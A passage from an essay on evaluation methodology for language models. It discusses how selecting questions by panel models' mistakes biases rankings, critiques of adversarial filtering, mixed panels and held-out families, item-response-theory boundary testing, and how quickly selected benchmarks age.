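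The penalty also affected models that weren't used to select the questions. Grok 4.1 Fast isn't in the ranking, so xAI's whole shift comes from Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3. Without DeepSeek V3.1, the DeepSeek shift is still 0.058. Without Llama 4 Maverick, the Meta shift is 0.116, but that comes from a single model, Llama 3.3 70B. The OpenAI average covers more than 20 configurations, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, so it could hide a larger effect on GPT-4o and the models most closely related to it.

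The developers rescored subsets of the finished test and did not repeat the selection on the full pool. A true leave-one-out selection would have included some sentences that the finished test lacks, so the shifts could differ somewhat.

The best evidence of transfer in *M-GATE* comes from Claude Fable 5, a June 2026 model from Anthropic, which had no models on the panel. It scored 0.89 on 541 valid sentences that had fooled at most one panel model, but only 0.36 on the selected test, where each sentence had fooled at least two of the five. The 541 sentences were picked because the panel found them fairly easy, so *M-GATE*'s description of them as having no adversarial selection isn't quite right. The gap therefore overstates the effect of selection compared with a random sample. Even so, sentences that fooled a panel of mostly older or cheaper models were also much harder for a newer model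 from another company.

### Bowman and Dahl's objection

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that questions a current model fails are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. A test of reading comprehension should cover all the skills that reading requires. The filter removes questions that test skills the selection model has mastered, so a later model could lose one of those skills and still get the same score.

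They also worry about incentives, because a new model can beat the selection model on such a test by making fewer mistakes or just by making different ones. For example, they suggest that a developer could avoid all the data used to pretrain the selection model so that the two models' mistakes overlap less. In the invented transfer table, B gets about half of A's selected questions right and A gets 10% right, so a developer could announce B as a large improvement even though it is worse than A on the pool.

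*Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (Li and Huang, 2026) shows how even light selection can change what a test covers. Its test is about Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling, and began with 1,500 questions on theory and 1,500 on individual cases. Li and Huang used the results of six models, along with quotas for each topic, to cut the 3,000 questions to 2,492. The models had got nearly all of the discarded questions right. The share of theory questions rose from 50% to 58%, even though the models found theory easier. Because the same six models also supplied the final scores, Li and Huang say the result is not an independent test.

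One reply to Bowman and Dahl is that a test of misleading questions doesn't need to cover a whole skill, because it collects one kind of failure and nobody should treat it as a measure of general reading comprehension. This resolves the complaint about coverage if the developer describes the test that way. The complaint about incentives remains, because people will still compare models on the test.

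The evidence on shared errors is a better reply to that. If strong models tend to make the same mistakes, a developer can't easily produce a model that is different without being better. But the errors overlap only partly. Phang and colleagues found lower ranks for models that shared the filter's base, and *M-GATE* found penalties for three of five families. Huang, Chen and colleagues argue that selecting for difficulty is acceptable as long as the developer checks that the ranking holds. I think that standard is about right, though they checked a much milder rule than the ones Bowman and Dahl had in mind.

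Bowman and Dahl still see a role for adversarial testing. They suggest keeping an ordinary benchmark for regular use and holding occasional competitions to see how hard it is to find valid questions that each system gets wrong. In terms of the transfer table, such a competition compares the effort needed to find each row's questions, so no model is tested on questions selected from another model's mistakes.

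### Panels, held-out families and boundary questions

Using a mixed panel changes which questions are selected. Suppose a question in the invented pool now passes only if A and B each get it wrong five times out of five. About 14 questions pass, and nearly all of them are among the 40 that mislead every model. C, which had no part in the selection, gets 90% of them wrong. This rule selects fewer questions, 14 instead of 59, and takes about twice as many samples if the developer doesn't stop early.

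The rule for selecting questions matters as much as the choice of models on the panel. Keeping only questions that several models fail favours weaknesses the models share, while keeping any question that at least one model fails also collects weaknesses specific to each model. The panel should also include models from different developers, since five versions of GPT would probably share many weaknesses.

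A panel of models does not filter out broken questions, because a wrong answer key counts against every model on the panel. Phang and colleagues suggest mixed panels as a possible way to reduce the penalty on any one model. But they note that filtering with each of their models favoured examples on which human annotators disagreed, so combining the models would not remove that problem.

A developer can measure the problem without changing the questions by holding out a family. The developer leaves every model from one company out of the selection and compares the rise in that family's errors with the rises for the panel's families. The Grok results show that excluding only the panel member isn't enough. A family can also include models from more than one company. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a DeepSeek model built on a Meta model.

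Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, propose a more radical change, which they call Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. Instead of looking for questions that a model always fails, they look for questions it passes about half the time. Their search gives each candidate a reward of

$$r = 1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

where $p$ is the model's pass rate. A question that the model passes half the time earns the full reward of 1, and one that it always fails earns nothing, so this search throws away exactly the questions that an all-wrong rule keeps.

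Every model would then score about 50% on its own questions, which is useless for comparison. So Wang, Yu and Zhang place all questions and models on a common scale, using the simplest form of item response theory. The probability that a model with ability $\theta$ passes a question of difficulty $\beta$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

which is 50% when the two are equal. The procedure has four steps:

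1. Nine open-weight models answer each candidate question 40 times.
2. The developer keeps a question if at least one of the nine passes it between 20% and 80% of the time, and estimates its difficulty from all nine.
3. A new model answers questions near its estimated ability, and the estimate improves with each answer.
4. If the new model turns out to be beyond the panel's range, a search creates questions near its 50% point. The nine original models answer those too, which places the new questions on the old scale.

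Wang, Yu and Zhang used this for four kinds of behaviour, including following instructions and resisting pressure to agree with a user. When they removed each panel model in turn, the order of the questions hardly changed (the lowest rank correlation was 0.978). No model's ability moved by more than 0.082 on the scale, which is about two percentage points for a question near the 50% mark.

They also tested five models from families not in the panel. Seven of the 20 combinations of model and behaviour fell outside the panel's range, and the estimates for those seven were less steady. For example, Falcon-H1R-7B's estimated ability to refuse harmful requests was 4.91 from the adaptive test, 3.60 from all the existing questions, and 3.28 after the search added new ones.

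The method's formula assumes that a question is equally difficult for every model, so it can't properly place a question that misleads only A on its difficulty scale. Pass rates on the boundary questions typically differed from the formula's predictions by 14 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model and behaviour, compared with about eight points from chance alone. Some of that misfit is presumably because some questions are harder for particular models, which a transfer table would show.

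Boundary questions are good for ranking models, especially when their abilities differ widely, but not for collecting misleading questions, because a model that is right half the time isn't reliably misled. A panel of models from several families seems better for that purpose, with a rule that most of them must fail a question and at least one more family held out as a check. Sampling three models five times each also takes only 15 answers per question, compared with 360 for Dynamic Boundary Evaluation's panel.

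### How quickly a selected test ages

The models that matter most to a developer may not exist when the questions are selected. Huang, Chen and colleagues froze their seven-model panel on August 24, 2026. On the finished test, those models scored between 46.9% and 74.6%, the range of difficulty the developers wanted. They report that newer models scored above that range within about six weeks. By October 14, their leaderboard had 108 models, of which 22 scored above the range and only 29 within it. The best, a Gemini model, scored 91.6%.

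Ageing doesn't explain all of this, because the panel contained only open-weight models, and some commercial models might have scored above 74.6% on the day it was frozen. To measure ageing, a developer would have to separate models released after that date from older models that weren't on the panel.

The test's stated difficulty was no longer accurate after six weeks, but the test could still separate models. Huang, Chen and colleagues treat these as two separate measures of how long a test lasts. Leaderboard scores ranged from 0% to 91.6%, although the lowest scores are partly due to models not putting their answers in the required format.

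Questions selected more strictly may stay hard for longer. The panel for *M-GATE* included GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, yet the best scores on the selected sentences in July 2026 were only 0.36. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but it makes sense that questions that several models get wrong would outlast questions that one model in seven happens to miss. *M-GATE* also keeps its test sentences private so that future models can't learn the answers from the web.

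When a test becomes too easy, the developer can select again from the same pool with newer models. Huang, Chen and colleagues publish the difficulty of each question for this reason. The new version will be hard again, but its questions will be chosen based on the new panel's mistakes, so its scores can't be compared with the old ones. Running a few older models on both versions would show how much of any change in scores comes from the questions.
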